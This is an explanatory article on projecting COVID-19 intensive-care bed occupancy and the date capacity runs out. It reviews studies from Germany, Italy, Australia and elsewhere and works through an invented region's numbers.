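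Changes in the growth of cases also help to estimate how long patients stay in intensive care, even without admissions data. Rave and Kauermann (2025), in *Deriving Duration Time from Occupancy Data*, estimated lengths of stay from local infection rates and the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care in 400 German districts between August and December 2021, when infections rose, fell and rose again. They estimated that half the patients had left by their sixth day in intensive care, 80% by the 17th and 90% after 22 days. The method needs occupancy to change, because if it stays constant, every distribution of stays fits equally well and the procedure returns an equal chance of leaving on each day. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated data, for which they knew the true chances of leaving, its estimates were biased towards equal chances, so they added a correction.

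Patients moving between districts also complicated the German data. Rave and Kauermann underestimated admissions in Berlin and overestimated them in Brandenburg, the state that surrounds it. They suspect that Berlin's hospitals admitted many patients from Brandenburg.

### Fits for Berlin, Lombardy and Madrid

Ritter and colleagues applied the simple version of the sum, with one lag and one length of stay, to three regions in early 2020. For each region, they chose the ICU fraction, lag and length of stay that gave the smallest root mean squared error, a measure of the typical gap between calculated and actual occupancy. They used data only up to seven days after each region's lockdown, before the lockdown could have much effect.

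| Region | ICU fraction | Lag | Length of stay | Error as a share of average occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 6% | 6 days | 12 days | 21% |
| Lombardy | 18% | 0 days | 3 days | 18% |
| Madrid | 15% | 3 days | 8 days | 25% |

The squared correlation between calculated and actual occupancy was 0.97 or 0.98 in all three regions. This is weak evidence for the lag and length of stay used in the calculation, because any two series that grow exponentially over the same few weeks will correlate almost perfectly.

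The researchers used the fitted values to project occupancy over two months at different growth rates. In Berlin, only growth of 4% a day or less would keep occupancy below the existing 1,045 beds until the end of May. At 5% a day, occupancy would stay below the planned 2,267 beds through May but exceed that number in June.

A plausible explanation for the high ICU fractions and short lags in Lombardy and Madrid is that both regions mainly tested people who were already seriously ill. The three-day stay in Lombardy is harder to accept. Ritter and colleagues themselves call it rather short and cite a median ICU stay of nine days from patient records in the region. They suggest that overloaded hospitals had higher death rates, which shortened stays. But Overton and colleagues report that patients in England who died in intensive care during the first wave had spent an average of 11.8 days there,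 so even many deaths would not easily bring the average down to three.

The identification problem is a better explanation. Lombardy's growth was the steadiest of the three, at 23% a day over the whole period and 21% in the last week, whereas Berlin's fell from 19% to 11%. If daily cases grow by a constant 23%, an ICU fraction of 18% gives 0.45 occupied beds per daily case with no lag and a three-day stay, and 0.44 with a three-day lag and a nine-day stay. The two would be hard to tell apart from occupancy data, but if cases had levelled off at 1,000 a day, the first would give 540 occupied beds and the second 1,620.

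The Lombardy estimate also changed easily. In a July 2020 preprint, Ritter and colleagues fitted a stay of four days, using a different series of case counts. When they later fitted data for all of March 2020, they got an ICU fraction of 12%, a lag of one day and a stay of five days.

That later fit was part of a check in which they estimated the values separately for each month of 2020:

| Month | Berlin: ICU fraction | Berlin: stay (days) | Berlin: error | Lombardy: ICU fraction | Lombardy: stay (days) | Lombardy: error |
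|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6% | 12 | 18% | 12% | 5 | 12% |
| April | 10% | 14 | 32% | 20% | 4 | 22% |
| May | 20% | 10 | 50% | 17% | 3 | 29% |
| June | 18% | 4 | 45% | 20% | 2 | 41% |
| July | 11% | 6 | 31% | 10% | 3 | 30% |
| August | 4% | 6 | 32% | 3% | 6 | 18% |
| September | 3% | 6 | 20% | 2% | 7 | 21% |
| October | 4% | 6 | 15% | 1% | 7 | 13% |
| November | 5% | 5 | 15% | 2% | 5 | 16% |
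| December | 5% | 7 | 15% | 6% | 4 | 24% |

The ICU fraction in Lombardy fell from 20% in June to 1% in October. Wider testing, which adds mild cases to the count, probably explains much of this fall, and better protection of older people may have contributed. The age of those infected also mattered. In Berlin, people aged 70 or over made up about 20% of reported infections in April and December but only 2% in August.

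Some of the other changes are more likely to come from the fitting than from the hospitals. Berlin's lag went from six days in March to zero in April, eight in May, zero in June and nine in July, which changes in care couldn't plausibly produce. Lombardy's stay was shortest in June, at two days. Overload can't explain this, because the average number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care had fallen from about 1,000 in April to about 80 by then. The rise in Berlin's ICU fraction between March and May may also be an artefact. When cases fall quickly, patients with very long stays still occupy beds, and a model that discharges every patient after the same number of days can match the number of occupied beds only by raising the ICU fraction.

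The model fitted best in March and October, when cases were growing exponentially, and worst in May and June. Ritter and colleagues conclude that it is particularly suitable for exponential phases. That is true for matching occupancy, but a good match in those phases is least informative about the ICU fraction, lag and stay. The researchers also measured the errors on the same data they used to choose the values, so the errors don't show how accurate a projection would have been.

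### Stays that vary between patients

ICU stays vary widely. *Tackling the Waves of COVID-19*, a planning study, reports that 89 ICU patients in five hospitals near Munich stayed an average of 13.8 days, with a standard deviation of 14.8 days. Overton and colleagues also found standard deviations close to the averages in England. An exponential distribution, in which a patient has the same chance of leaving every day, describes such stays much better than a fixed length does, because its standard deviation equals its average.

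With exponentially distributed stays that average W days, the formula for constant growth becomes:

N = f · c · e^(−rL) · W / (1 + rW)

The region would then have 19 occupied beds today instead of 24, because many patients would leave within a few days, and the long-stay patients still in beds would come from the small groups admitted weeks ago. If cases levelled off at 400 a day, occupancy would still approach 120 beds, by Little's law, but more slowly. It would reach 94 after 17 days, and the remaining increase would take several more weeks.

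Palomo and colleagues explain the effect with a version of Little's law for changing admissions. Expected occupancy is the average stay multiplied by the expected admission rate at a random earlier moment. That moment is on average E[W²]/(2E[W]) days in the past, where W is the length of stay in days and E denotes an average. This is five days for a fixed ten-day stay and ten days for an exponentially distributed stay with the same average. When admissions are growing, the rate was lower further back, so the exponentially distributed stay gives a lower expected occupancy.

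Akbari-Moghaddam and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in Calgary, where admissions varied over time without growing exponentially. They held the average stay constant, changed how much stays varied, and recalculated the beds each unit would need to keep the daily risk of overload below 5%. Compared with the observed variation, the units needed 4% to 11% more beds when stays were identical and up to 7% fewer when the variance was 80% higher. This contradicts the usual expectation that variability worsens congestion. In their model, infants never queue for a bed, and varied stays spread out the discharges, so fewer large groups overlap.

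Occupancy varies by chance from day to day, even if a planner knows every average. If patients arrive independently and their stays don't affect one another, occupancy follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected occupancy is 24 beds, the standard deviation is about five, and the actual number would be between 15 and 34 on most days. Clusters of infections would widen this range. As with case counts, chance matters more when numbers are small, so it affects a single hospital more than a large region.

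Planners can reduce the uncertainty in projections for the next few days by starting with the patients already in beds. *A stochastic programming approach for dynamic allocation of bed capacity* (2023) presents a method for sharing COVID-19 patients between hospitals. It calculates each current patient's chance of still being in the ward from the time they have already spent there, then adds the expected number of new arrivals who will not yet have left.

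### Why early estimates of stay are too short

During an outbreak, estimating the length of stay from patients who have already left intensive care gives too low a figure, because these are mostly the patients with short stays. Someone admitted a week ago is included only if their stay lasted less than a week. Exponential growth makes the bias worse because it means more of the patients were admitted recently. In the invented region, if stays were exponentially distributed with a true average of ten days, the patients discharged so far would have stayed an average of only 4.2 days.

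*Biased and unbiased estimation of the average length of stay* shows that a larger sample doesn't remove the bias in estimates of how long COVID-19 patients stay in intensive care. It includes an estimate from 72 hospitals in Lombardy among the biased ones. The nine-day median that Ritter and colleagues cite comes from the same group of hospitals, so the true figure was probably higher, which makes a three-day stay even less credible.

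Vekaria, Overton and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, used English data up to 26 May 2020 to compare ways of correcting for the underrepresentation of long stays among completed ones. Survival analysis includes patients who are still in bed, counting their time so far as a minimum length of stay. Another method uses only completed stays and adjusts for the missing long ones. On national data, the two methods gave average ICU stays of 12.4 and 13.4 days. A more detailed survival model, which follows patients from one ward to another, gave 18.9 days for hospitals in Manchester. The national records were very incomplete, containing only 4,071 of the 23,504 hospital deaths attributed to COVID-19 by that date, so the gap between the national and Manchester figures may reflect the data as much as local differences in care.

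In the invented region, replacing a 12.4-day stay with an 18.9-day one would add only about three beds to today's occupancy, but it would add 78 if cases levelled off at 400 a day.

### What changes the ICU fraction and length of stay

The ICU fraction depends on how ill infected people become and on how many infections testing finds. *Age‐specific severity of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2* estimates that the share of all infections in the Netherlands that led to intensive care barely changed between February 2020 and June 2021, at 0.36%, 0.36% and 0.35% in three successive periods. With a risk of 0.36% per infection, the ICU fraction is 3.6% of reported cases if testing finds one infection in ten, and 0.7% if it finds half. A planner who keeps using the old fraction after testing expands will project far too many patients, because the extra testing raises the number of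 reported cases but not the number of people who need a bed.

Borrowing an ICU fraction from another place is therefore risky. *A systematic literature review on public health and healthcare resources*, which collects figures for pandemic planning, found published values from 4.6% to 8.7% of all COVID-19 cases, and one study that gave 1.4% of laboratory-confirmed cases. With the region's other values unchanged, fractions from 1.4% to 8.7% would mean 11 to 70 beds today.

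An infected person's risk of entering intensive care depends strongly on age. In the Dutch data, it rose almost exponentially from people in their twenties to those in their seventies, then fell among those aged 80 or over. An outbreak that begins among students and later reaches their grandparents will have a rising ICU fraction even if nothing else changes. *Age-structured* models deal with this by applying a separate fraction to each age group's cases.

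Vaccination lowers the ICU fraction if it protects people against severe illness more than it protects them against infection. In one study in the planning review, ICU admissions per 100,000 people were 230.6 among the unvaccinated, 30.8 among the vaccinated and 5.5 among those with a booster. These rates overstate the change in the ICU fraction, because vaccinated people were also less likely to become cases. *Transmissibility, hospitalization, and intensive care admissions due to omicron compared to delta* reports more direct evidence from Catalonia, where a smaller share of detected cases entered intensive care among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people.

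New variants can raise or lower the ICU fraction. *The Clinical Severity of COVID-19 Variants of Concern* reports that people in British Columbia infected with the Delta variant in 2021 were about twice as likely to enter intensive care as those infected with the earlier Alpha variant, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The risk with Omicron was about a quarter lower than with Alpha. In Catalonia, the share of detected cases who entered intensive care within 14 days fell from 0.8% under Delta to 0.1% under Omicron. The estimated relative risk was 0.25, a smaller drop than the raw percentages suggest, so a change in who was infected probably accounts for part of the fall.

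The length of stay also changes. Overton and colleagues found that in England the average time from ICU admission to leaving the unit alive fell from 15.9 days in the first wave to 8.6 in the second, while the average time from admission to death rose from 11.8 days to 15.3. Better treatment could explain both changes, as could younger patients, who recover faster and take longer to die. About 36% of ICU patients died in the first wave and 29% in the second, so the average stay for all patients fell from roughly 14.5 days to 10.5. At a steady rate of admissions, this would reduce the number of occupied beds by more than a quarter.

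ICU stays shortened again with Omicron. *Characteristics and outcomes of COVID-19 patients during B.1.1.529 (Omicron) dominance*, which covers 89 German hospitals, gives an average ICU stay of 4.5 days under Delta and 3.2 under Omicron. Combining these stays with the Catalan ICU fractions suggests that, at a steady 1,000 cases a day, patients would occupy roughly 36 beds under Delta and roughly three under Omicron.

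Hospital practice also affects who enters intensive care. In Denmark, 13% of hospitalised COVID-19 patients entered intensive care in the first wave and 8% afterwards, according to *Changes over time in characteristics, resource use and outcomes among ICU patients*. Early estimates for a new variant can be very uncertain because they are based on few patients. Norway's first comparison of Omicron with Delta, *Reduced risk of hospitalisation among reported COVID-19 cases*, included only seven Omicron patients in intensive care. It estimated that hospitalised Omicron patients had half the risk of entering intensive care that Delta patients had, but the 95% range ran from a fifth of the Delta risk to 1.29 times that risk.

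Since these values drift, planners need to keep re-estimating them. *Intensive care unit occupancy predictions in the COVID-19 pandemic* argues for treating the ICU fraction as changing over time and estimating it from current data for each age group. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a simpler correction used by Austria's official forecasters. They calculated admissions from delayed case counts, then calculated occupancy using the observed distribution of intensive-care stays, which averaged 13.4 days in early 2021. They then scaled admissions in each federal state until the calculated occupancy matched the current number of patients.

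Scaling gives a projection the right starting point, but it can't correct a wrong lag or length of stay. If the assumed stay is too short and growth slows, actual occupancy will rise above the calculated number. Forecasters would then have to increase the scaling factor, which would make it look as if a larger share of cases needed intensive care.

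## Setting the capacity limit and calculating the date it is reached

The invented region has 24 epidemic patients in intensive care today, and their number is growing at r = 0.14. The region has 500 staffed ICU beds. Other patients, such as people recovering from heart surgery or road accidents, normally fill 400 of them, leaving 100 free. Hospitals can free another 60 by postponing planned operations and can staff 40 extra beds. Epidemic patients would then have 200 beds available and would fill them in about 15 days.

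### Which beds count

A bed adds to available capacity only if it has equipment and staff, no other patient needs it, and the epidemic's patients can get to it. In official counts, "available" often has a looser meaning. *Increasing ICU capacity to accommodate higher demand during the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Litton, Huckson and colleagues, 2021) uses Australian registry definitions, in which an available bed is fully staffed and equipped, whether or not a patient is in it, and a "physical" bed is equipped but not staffed.

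Counting occupied beds as free makes the projected date for running out much too late. Meares and Jones (2020), in *When a system breaks*, set Australia's limit at all of its roughly 2,300 ICU beds, which they expected to fill when the country had 23,000 cases. If other patients had occupied 80% of those beds, the limit would have been 460 beds. With cases growing by 20% a day, as in their model, these would have filled almost nine days earlier.

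Small differences in normal occupancy matter because they can change the number of free beds by a large proportion. If other patients filled 90% of the region's 500 beds instead of 80%, free beds would halve from 100 to 50. Staff absence has a similar effect. If illness among nurses closed 5% of all beds, the region would lose 25 of its 100 free beds.

Published figures for normal occupancy vary widely, even for one country. *Regional Resource Assessment During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Italy* reports that Italy's roughly 5,200 ICU beds were planned around an average occupancy of 80%. Molinari, Pistoia and Antonelli (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2*, report that Lombardy's 720 beds were 85% to 90% full in winter, which would leave 72 to 108 free. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* assumed that non-COVID patients filled about 50% of Italian ICU beds,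 which would leave 360 free in Lombardy. At the region's early growth rate of 23% a day, COVID-19 patients would take six to eight days longer to fill 360 beds than to fill 72 to 108.

### How far hospitals can raise the limit

In March 2020, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society asked the directors of Australia's ICUs how many beds they could add in a disaster. The country had 2,378 staffed ICU beds, and the directors reported that they could add 4,258. But the ICUs had too few ventilators for that many beds and would have needed up to 40,000 more nurses.

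Litton and colleagues repeated the survey in August and September 2021, this time asking what hospitals could do with their normal staffing levels. Australia then had 2,183 staffed beds. Its ICUs had room for another 813, and other parts of the hospitals, such as recovery areas, had room for 2,627. Ventilators no longer limited capacity, since hospitals had 7,196, more than the maximum number of beds, but nurses did. Hospitals could provide the equivalent of 1,883 extra full-time ICU nurses for a month. Each bed needs about 4.9 of them to cover every shift, so the extra nurses could staff only 383 beds.

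The choice between these figures can change the projected date by more than a week. Suppose other patients filled 80% of the 2,183 staffed beds, leaving 437 for the epidemic. At r = 0.14, the 383 extra staffed beds would delay the crossing date by 4.5 days, while all 3,440 extra bed spaces would delay it by almost 16. *Mitigating the SARS-CoV-2 Delta disease burden in Australia* used the smaller figure and looked for combinations of vaccination and restrictions that would keep extra ICU demand below 383 beds.

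Hospitals can go further by giving each nurse more patients. At half the normal ratio, the same 1,883 nurses could staff about 767 beds. This makes care worse. Litton and colleagues note that ICU patients in the United States and Europe did significantly worse in 2020 when hospitals had to compromise on staffing and use unfamiliar spaces. Even so, ICU bed capacity rose by 160% during the spring of 2020 in the 67 centres that replied to a Spanish survey, *All for One and One for All* (Nunez-Villaveiran, González-Castro and colleagues, 2020). A planner should therefore say what standard of care a capacity figure assumes.

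Postponing planned surgery needs no new staff, but its effect depends on how many ICU beds surgical patients normally occupy after planned operations. Litton and colleagues expect it to help less in rural Australia, where ICUs have fewer of these patients.

### The formula for the crossing date

At a constant growth rate r, the N patients in beds today become N × e^(rT) after T days. Setting this equal to the available capacity, C, and solving for T gives:

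T = ln(C/N) / r

For the region, C/N is 200/24, or 8.3, and ln(8.3)/0.14 is about 15 days. The doubling time gives the same result, because the number of patients must double about three times to rise from 24 to 200, and each doubling takes five days.

The definition of capacity alone can move the date by more than a week:

| Beds the planner counts | Number | Days until they are full |
|---|---|---|
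| Free on a normal day | 100 | 10 |
| Free after hospitals postpone planned surgery | 160 | 14 |
| The same, with 40 extra staffed beds | 200 | 15 |
| All staffed beds, including occupied ones | 500 | 22 |

An error in the growth rate shifts the projected date more when that date is further away. With r = 0.12 instead of 0.14, the region would have about 18 days before beds run out, and with r = 0.16 about 13. The same errors would shift a date five days away by less than a day.

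Doubling the number of beds delays the date they run out by one doubling time, however many beds the region had before. If cases double every five days, going from 200 beds to 400 delays the date by five days, and so does going from 400 to 800. Meares and Jones found the same thing when they compared their limit of 23,000 cases for Australia with another estimate of 44,580. The higher limit was nearly twice as large but would be reached only three days later.

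C is fixed in the formula, but hospitals usually add beds gradually. If the region opened five more beds every day from today, occupancy would reach the limit on day 18, when the limit would be about 290. The 90 extra beds would delay the shortage by less than three days.

When planners calculate N from reported cases instead of counting patients, errors in the conversion move the date too. Halving the ICU fraction halves N and delays the date by one doubling time, or five days. Each extra day of lag between report and admission delays the date by one day, since the same patients arrive a day later. Raising the length of stay from 10 to 20 days brings the date forward by only about a day and a half.

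Planners should count the patients in beds wherever they can, because this removes all three of these errors from the starting point. Many countries now collect these counts. The documentation for the German intensive-care register, *Intensivkapazitaeten und COVID 19 Intensivbettenbelegung in Deutschland*, describes how about 1,300 hospitals are legally required to report their COVID-19 patients in intensive care by noon every day. Australia set up a similar national system in 2020, which Pilcher, Coatsworth and colleagues (2021) describe in *A national system for monitoring intensive care unit demand and capacity*.

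The count should include patients who are waiting for a test result. Römmele, Neidel and colleagues (2020) report in *Bettenkapazitätssteuerung in Zeiten der COVID-19-Pandemie* that 84 patients had entered the COVID-19 intensive-care unit at the University Hospital in Augsburg by 12 April 2020, but only 38 of them turned out to have the disease. The others needed beds in the same unit until doctors could rule out COVID-19.

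### From a single date to a range

A planner who isn't sure of the inputs can use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a plausible value for each uncertain input, calculates the date the limit is reached, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give a range of possible dates.

For the region, suppose N is a count of 24 patients, r has a 95% range of 0.11 to 0.17, and any capacity from 150 to 250 beds is equally likely. About 95% of the simulated dates then fall between 12 and 20 days from now. The range extends further on the late side because lowering r by a given amount delays the date more than raising r by the same amount advances it.

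If the planner has to infer N from cases, the range widens to about 9 to 21 days, assuming the ICU fraction is between half and double the 3% estimate and the lag is five to nine days. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the ICU fraction. The growth rate contributes less than before because a lower r slows growth but also implies that more beds are already occupied, and these effects partly cancel out.

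Drawing each input separately can exaggerate the uncertainty. If a planner has estimated the ICU fraction, lag and length of stay together from occupancy data, the simulation should draw them together, or it will include combinations that don't fit the data.

Römmele and colleagues used this method in Augsburg, with 10,000 runs. For each input they set a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For a COVID-19 patient's stay in intensive care, these were one, five and 22 days. On 3 April 2020 they projected that the hospital would need between 21 and 34 ICU beds on 12 April, and it used 22. They think the number was at the low end because restrictions on contact had slowed the epidemic.

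On 23 March 2020, Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues projected that patients would fill three Philadelphia hospitals in 31 to 53 days (*Locally Informed Simulation to Predict Hospital Capacity Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Their model, in which growth slows as people become immune, used 1,000 random draws and a doubling time of six days. With a doubling time of ten days, only 40% of the runs ever filled the ICU beds. The other runs have no crossing date, so planners need to report the chance of reaching the limit as well as the range of dates.

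The Philadelphia dates are probably later than their assumptions imply. Weissman and colleagues compared the number of COVID-19 patients with all the beds in the three hospitals because they couldn't estimate how many other patients would stay away. They acknowledge that this understates total demand. If only a fifth of the beds had been available to COVID-19 patients, six-day doubling would have filled them about two weeks sooner.

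### Why the first hospital fills before the region

A regional limit of 200 beds applies only if any patient can use any free bed. Suppose the beds are split evenly among five hospitals, 40 in each, and no patients are transferred between them. The hospitals have 10, 6, 4, 2 and 2 epidemic patients today. At r = 0.14, the busiest hospital fills after ten days, five days before the regional date, while the region still has 104 free beds. The next two hospitals fill on days 14 and 16, and the last two on day 21.

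The region's ratio of patients to beds is an average of the hospitals' ratios, so at least one hospital must be at or above it. If growth is equal everywhere, the first hospital therefore fills no later than the region as a whole, and usually much sooner. Random variation in patient numbers makes the first full day earlier still. A 40-bed unit with an expected 29 patients will be full on about one day in 30, and at this growth rate the expected number reaches 29 two days before it reaches 40.

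Italy had the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* estimates that every Italian region except Lombardy and Trento had more ICU beds than its COVID-19 patients needed on 3 April 2020. Estimated capacity exceeded demand by 50% on average in the north and by 200% in the south. These estimates assume that other patients filled only half the beds, so the true surplus was probably smaller. A national total would still have hidden the shortage in Lombardy.

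Transferring patients between hospitals can bring the dates they reach capacity closer together. In 2020, Australian health officials used the national monitoring system to find ICUs under strain in Melbourne and move patients to units with more room. However, Litton and colleagues report that regional ICUs across the country normally send a total of only three to five patients a day to larger units, and they warn that a surge could overload the transport system. Calculating a separate date for a remote hospital is therefore safer.

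### The Institute for Disease Modeling's estimates

In April 2020, the Institute for Disease Modeling, an American research group, published *Model-based estimates of time to maximum bed occupancy for COVID-19 care* (Hagedorn, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). The paper defined available capacity as staffed beds minus those occupied by other patients. Using hospitals' own reports from 2018, the researchers found that US counties had an average of about 10 available ICU beds per 100,000 people. A quarter of counties had fewer than 6, and a quarter had more than 16.7. With the model's doubling time of six to seven days, a county with 16.7 available beds per 100,000 people would run out nine or ten days later than a county with 6, other things being equal.

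The researchers simulated an epidemic among 100,000 people, each with an average of 20 contacts, and used the resulting patients as input to a model of a hospital system. They counted time from the 100th infection, and people reduced their contacts from the third week. The model assumed that 5.8% of infected people needed intensive care, and that these patients spent the first half of a hospital stay of roughly 13 to 21 days in an ordinary bed. If no ICU bed was free, they waited in the ordinary bed, so a shortage of ICU beds also reduced the number of ordinary beds available.

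With a 40% reduction in contacts, nearly all hospitals ran out of beds within six weeks, and their ICUs then stayed full for around four months. With a 60% or 80% reduction, many hospitals never ran out. Most of the others ran out in the first few weeks, before the measures had taken full effect. With an 80% reduction, even areas with few ICU beds spent less than five weeks at the limit.

The report includes a worked example for a city of 100,000 people with 220 ordinary beds and 30 ICU beds, with half of each type occupied. Cancelling planned treatment raises the number of free ordinary beds from 110 to 143 but leaves the 15 free ICU beds unchanged. With a 60% reduction in contacts, the city would still run out of ICU beds in about three weeks.

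The ICU risk was almost certainly far too high. Hagedorn and colleagues took it from American data on people with symptoms, then applied it to everyone infected, including undetected cases. The later Dutch estimate was 0.36% of infections, about a sixteenth of the risk they used. Any difference in how hospitals in the two countries admit patients is unlikely to explain such a large gap. With the Dutch figure, demand for ICU beds would have lagged the simulated demand by four doublings, or 24 to 28 days at the model's growth rate, and its peak would have been a sixteenth as high. Many of the hospitals that filled in the simulation might never have filled.

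Some of the other assumptions made the dates too late. The doubling time of six to seven days was about twice the one measured in Europe that March. The report's method also started the count of days at either 100 infections or 19 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, as if the two happened on the same day. People enter hospital some days after infection, so a planner who waited for 19 hospitalisations would have projected a date that was too late by the length of that lag.

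### When full beds hide the need for more

Once beds are full, occupancy no longer measures need. If need in the region kept growing after day 15, 400 patients would need a bed by day 20, but occupancy would still be 200. A planner who fitted a growth rate to occupancy over those five days would get a value near zero and might conclude that the epidemic had stopped growing.

Meares and Jones believed that Lombardy had run out of intensive-care beds. The number of ICU patients there grew exponentially for the first 14 days of their data, then linearly. At the same point, mortality among hospitalised COVID-19 patients rose from about 8.8% to an average of 23%, and the share of them entering intensive care fell. The researchers suspected that some patients were dying because they couldn't get an ICU bed.

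The timing leaves some doubt about whether full beds explain the change to linear growth. If their first day was 24 February 2020, when the official data begin, growth became linear on 9 March. According to *Pressure on the Health-Care System and Intensive Care Utilization* (2022), a study of 43,538 hospital patients in Lombardy, COVID-19 patients began to outnumber the region's pre-pandemic ICU beds on 14 March. Hospitals had already opened 300 extra beds by 8 March. Full beds could explain a change on 9 March only if patients without COVID-19 still occupied many of them or if some hospitals filled well before the rest.

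Doctors were also treating more patients outside intensive care. Tonetti, Grasselli and colleagues (2020), in *Use of critical care resources during the first 2 weeks*, studied Lombardy and two neighbouring regions from 24 February to 8 March. The number of patients on breathing support outside ICUs rose from 4 to 260, while the share of COVID-19 inpatients in intensive care fell from 20.3% to 15.2%. The researchers conclude that treating patients outside ICUs avoided rationing. Intensive-care doctors had judged 73% of these patients unsuitable for more invasive treatment, but the researchers acknowledge that some eligible patients probably never reached an ICU.

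Slower spread could also be the cause, but it fits the later data better. Ritter and colleagues found that the growth of Lombardy's cases had barely slowed by 15 March. *The efficiency in the ordinary hospital bed management in Italy* reports that growth in Italian case numbers changed from exponential to linear in the last week of March, more than two weeks after the apparent change in ICU numbers.

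Part of the rise in mortality may come from the delay between admission and death. Patients in Tonetti and colleagues' study who died in intensive care typically did so after 11 days. When admissions grow by 23% a day, ten times as many patients are admitted today as 11 days ago, so dividing deaths by current patients gives a very low mortality rate. That rate rises as growth slows, even if each patient's chance of survival stays the same.

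The study of 43,538 patients provides the best evidence that pressure on beds changed who received intensive care. Between 14 March and 25 April, the odds that a patient aged 70 or over would enter intensive care were 53% lower than in the first weeks, and those admitted waited longer. For patients under 56, the odds fell by 35% and the wait changed little. This pattern is consistent with doctors giving scarce beds to the patients most likely to survive. But the chance of entering intensive care fell again for every age group after 25 April, when the pressure was easing, so a lack of beds can't explain the whole decline.

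Some theoretical models now include a change in the rate of hospital admission. In *Nonsmooth bifurcations and delay-induced stability switching in a Filippov system*, Bugalia, Kumar and Tripathi (2026) assume that infected people enter hospital at a constant rate until infections pass a threshold. The rate then drops and keeps falling as infections outgrow capacity, while new capacity is added only after a delay. Because the model assumes this drop, it can't show whether a real hospital system has reached its limit.

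Tomov, Batselova and Velikova (2022), in *COVID-19 Delta Wave Caused Early Overburden of Hospital Capacity*, tried to detect full hospitals in Bulgaria from the gap between expected and actual occupancy. Using data from 25 July to 3 September 2021, they modeled the number of hospital and ICU patients from the number of active cases and the share of cases aged over 60. They then compared the model's predictions with actual occupancy over the next 18 days. ICU occupancy fell even though the share of older people among the cases was rising, and they concluded that hospitals were turning away patients who needed care.

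The study by Tomov and colleagues can't establish that hospitals were full, because they say they accept any gap between predicted and actual occupancy as evidence of full hospitals and "not for evidence against the model". A fall in the ICU fraction or in the length of stay would also have produced a gap. The model's almost perfect fit is not reassuring, since they used 21-day averages, and each average shares 20 of its 21 days with the next. Full beds would also normally keep occupancy steady rather than make it fall. Tomov and colleagues argue that Bulgaria had reduced its capacity, citing reports of shortages in two regions and a government policy of treating more patients at home. Daily counts of free staffed beds, and of patients waiting for one, would be a much more direct test.

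## What happens to the date when an intervention slows the epidemic

The projection that the invented region will run out of beds in 15 days assumes that growth continues at r = 0.14. Suppose the region closes schools, restaurants and most shops today, and new infections immediately begin to fall by about 5% a day. The 200 beds will still fill on day 15, because almost everyone who will be in them by then has already caught the virus.

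### From a new measure to an intensive-care bed

A measure acts on infections, but planners see those infections only later. In early COVID-19 studies, the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms, averaged about five days. In British records from early 2020, Pellis and colleagues found an average of another 5.1 days between symptoms and hospital admission, compared with 4.4 in Hong Kong and 2.6 in Singapore. In a study of Chicago, *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, Runge, Richardson and colleagues (2022) put admission to intensive care ten days after the first symptoms. A measure therefore takes roughly two weeks to change ICU admissions, and longer to reduce occupancy.

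How soon case counts respond depends on who gets tested. Britain was testing mainly hospital patients in mid-March 2020, so most cases appeared in the counts about ten days after infection. Pellis and colleagues found that cases in Britain and Italy kept growing exponentially for about nine days after the first national measure, which was advice for people with symptoms to isolate in Britain (13 March) and the closure of schools in Italy (5 March). At the British growth rate of 0.24 per day, daily cases rose roughly eightfold in that time.

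The researchers presented this delay to SPI-M-O on 23 March, just before the first UK lockdown. With cases doubling every three days, the delay meant that hospital and ICU numbers would probably exceed the National Health Service's capacity even if the government acted at once.

The nine-day figure depends on which measure the count starts from. Italy had already locked down some towns and closed universities in the north on 22 and 23 February, so the school closures may not be the only cause of the later slowdown.

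The same problem affects an Italian estimate based on intensive care. Supino, d'Onofrio and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of containment measures in the Italian outbreak of COVID-19*, studied the 15 regions whose ICUs had not filled. The number of ICU patients grew at r = 0.213 until five days after the national lockdown of 9 March, then rose by about 104 a day, and levelled off about four weeks after the lockdown. The researchers note that five days is the typical incubation period, but few patients enter intensive care on the day their symptoms begin, so the lockdown can hardly explain a change that early. Earlier closures and people's own caution are more likely causes. *The Timing and Intensity of Social Distancing to Flatten the COVID-19 Curve*, a Spanish modelling study, also shows hospital demand slowing six days after the state of alarm, but only because its model assumes that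 people enter hospital as soon as the incubation period ends.

Scandinavia provides better evidence, because Sweden imposed far milder measures than its neighbours. In *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care*, Juranek and Zoutman (2021) found that the numbers of hospital and ICU patients in Denmark and Norway followed the same trend as Sweden's at first, then diverged two to three weeks after the lockdowns. They estimate that without strict measures the peak number of hospital patients would have been 2.5 times as high in Denmark and 3.5 times as high in Norway.

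### The calculation with two growth rates

In the invented region, a case is reported seven days after infection, and patients enter intensive care seven days after that and stay for ten days. If the growth rate of infections drops today from r = 0.14 to r = −0.05, reported cases keep growing for seven days, from 400 a day to 400 × e^0.98, or about 1,070. ICU admissions keep growing for 14 days, from 4.5 a day to 4.5 × e^1.96, or 32. Occupancy rises from 24 to 172 by day 14 and passes 200 on day 15.

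Occupancy continues to rise for as long as admissions exceed discharges. Each day's discharges are the patients admitted ten days earlier. So x days after admissions peak, the two numbers are:

admissions = 32 × e^(−0.05x)

discharges = 32 × e^(−0.14(10 − x))

Occupancy peaks when daily admissions equal daily discharges. If x is the number of days since admissions peaked, this happens when 0.05x = 0.14(10 − x), which gives x = 7.4, or around day 21. About 267 patients need beds that day, of whom about 70 were admitted in the last 2.6 days before admissions peaked and 197 have been admitted since. The region is short of beds for nearly two weeks.

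If the same measure had started a week ago, every peak would come seven days sooner and be smaller by a factor of e^0.98, or 2.7:

| Day | Daily cases, measure today | Beds needed, measure today | Daily cases, measure a week ago | Beds needed, measure a week ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 24 | 400 | 24 |
| 7 | 1,070 | 65 | 280 | 65 |
| 14 | 750 | 172 | 200 | 100 |
| 21 | 530 | 267 | 140 | 77 |
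| 28 | 370 | 206 | 99 | 54 |

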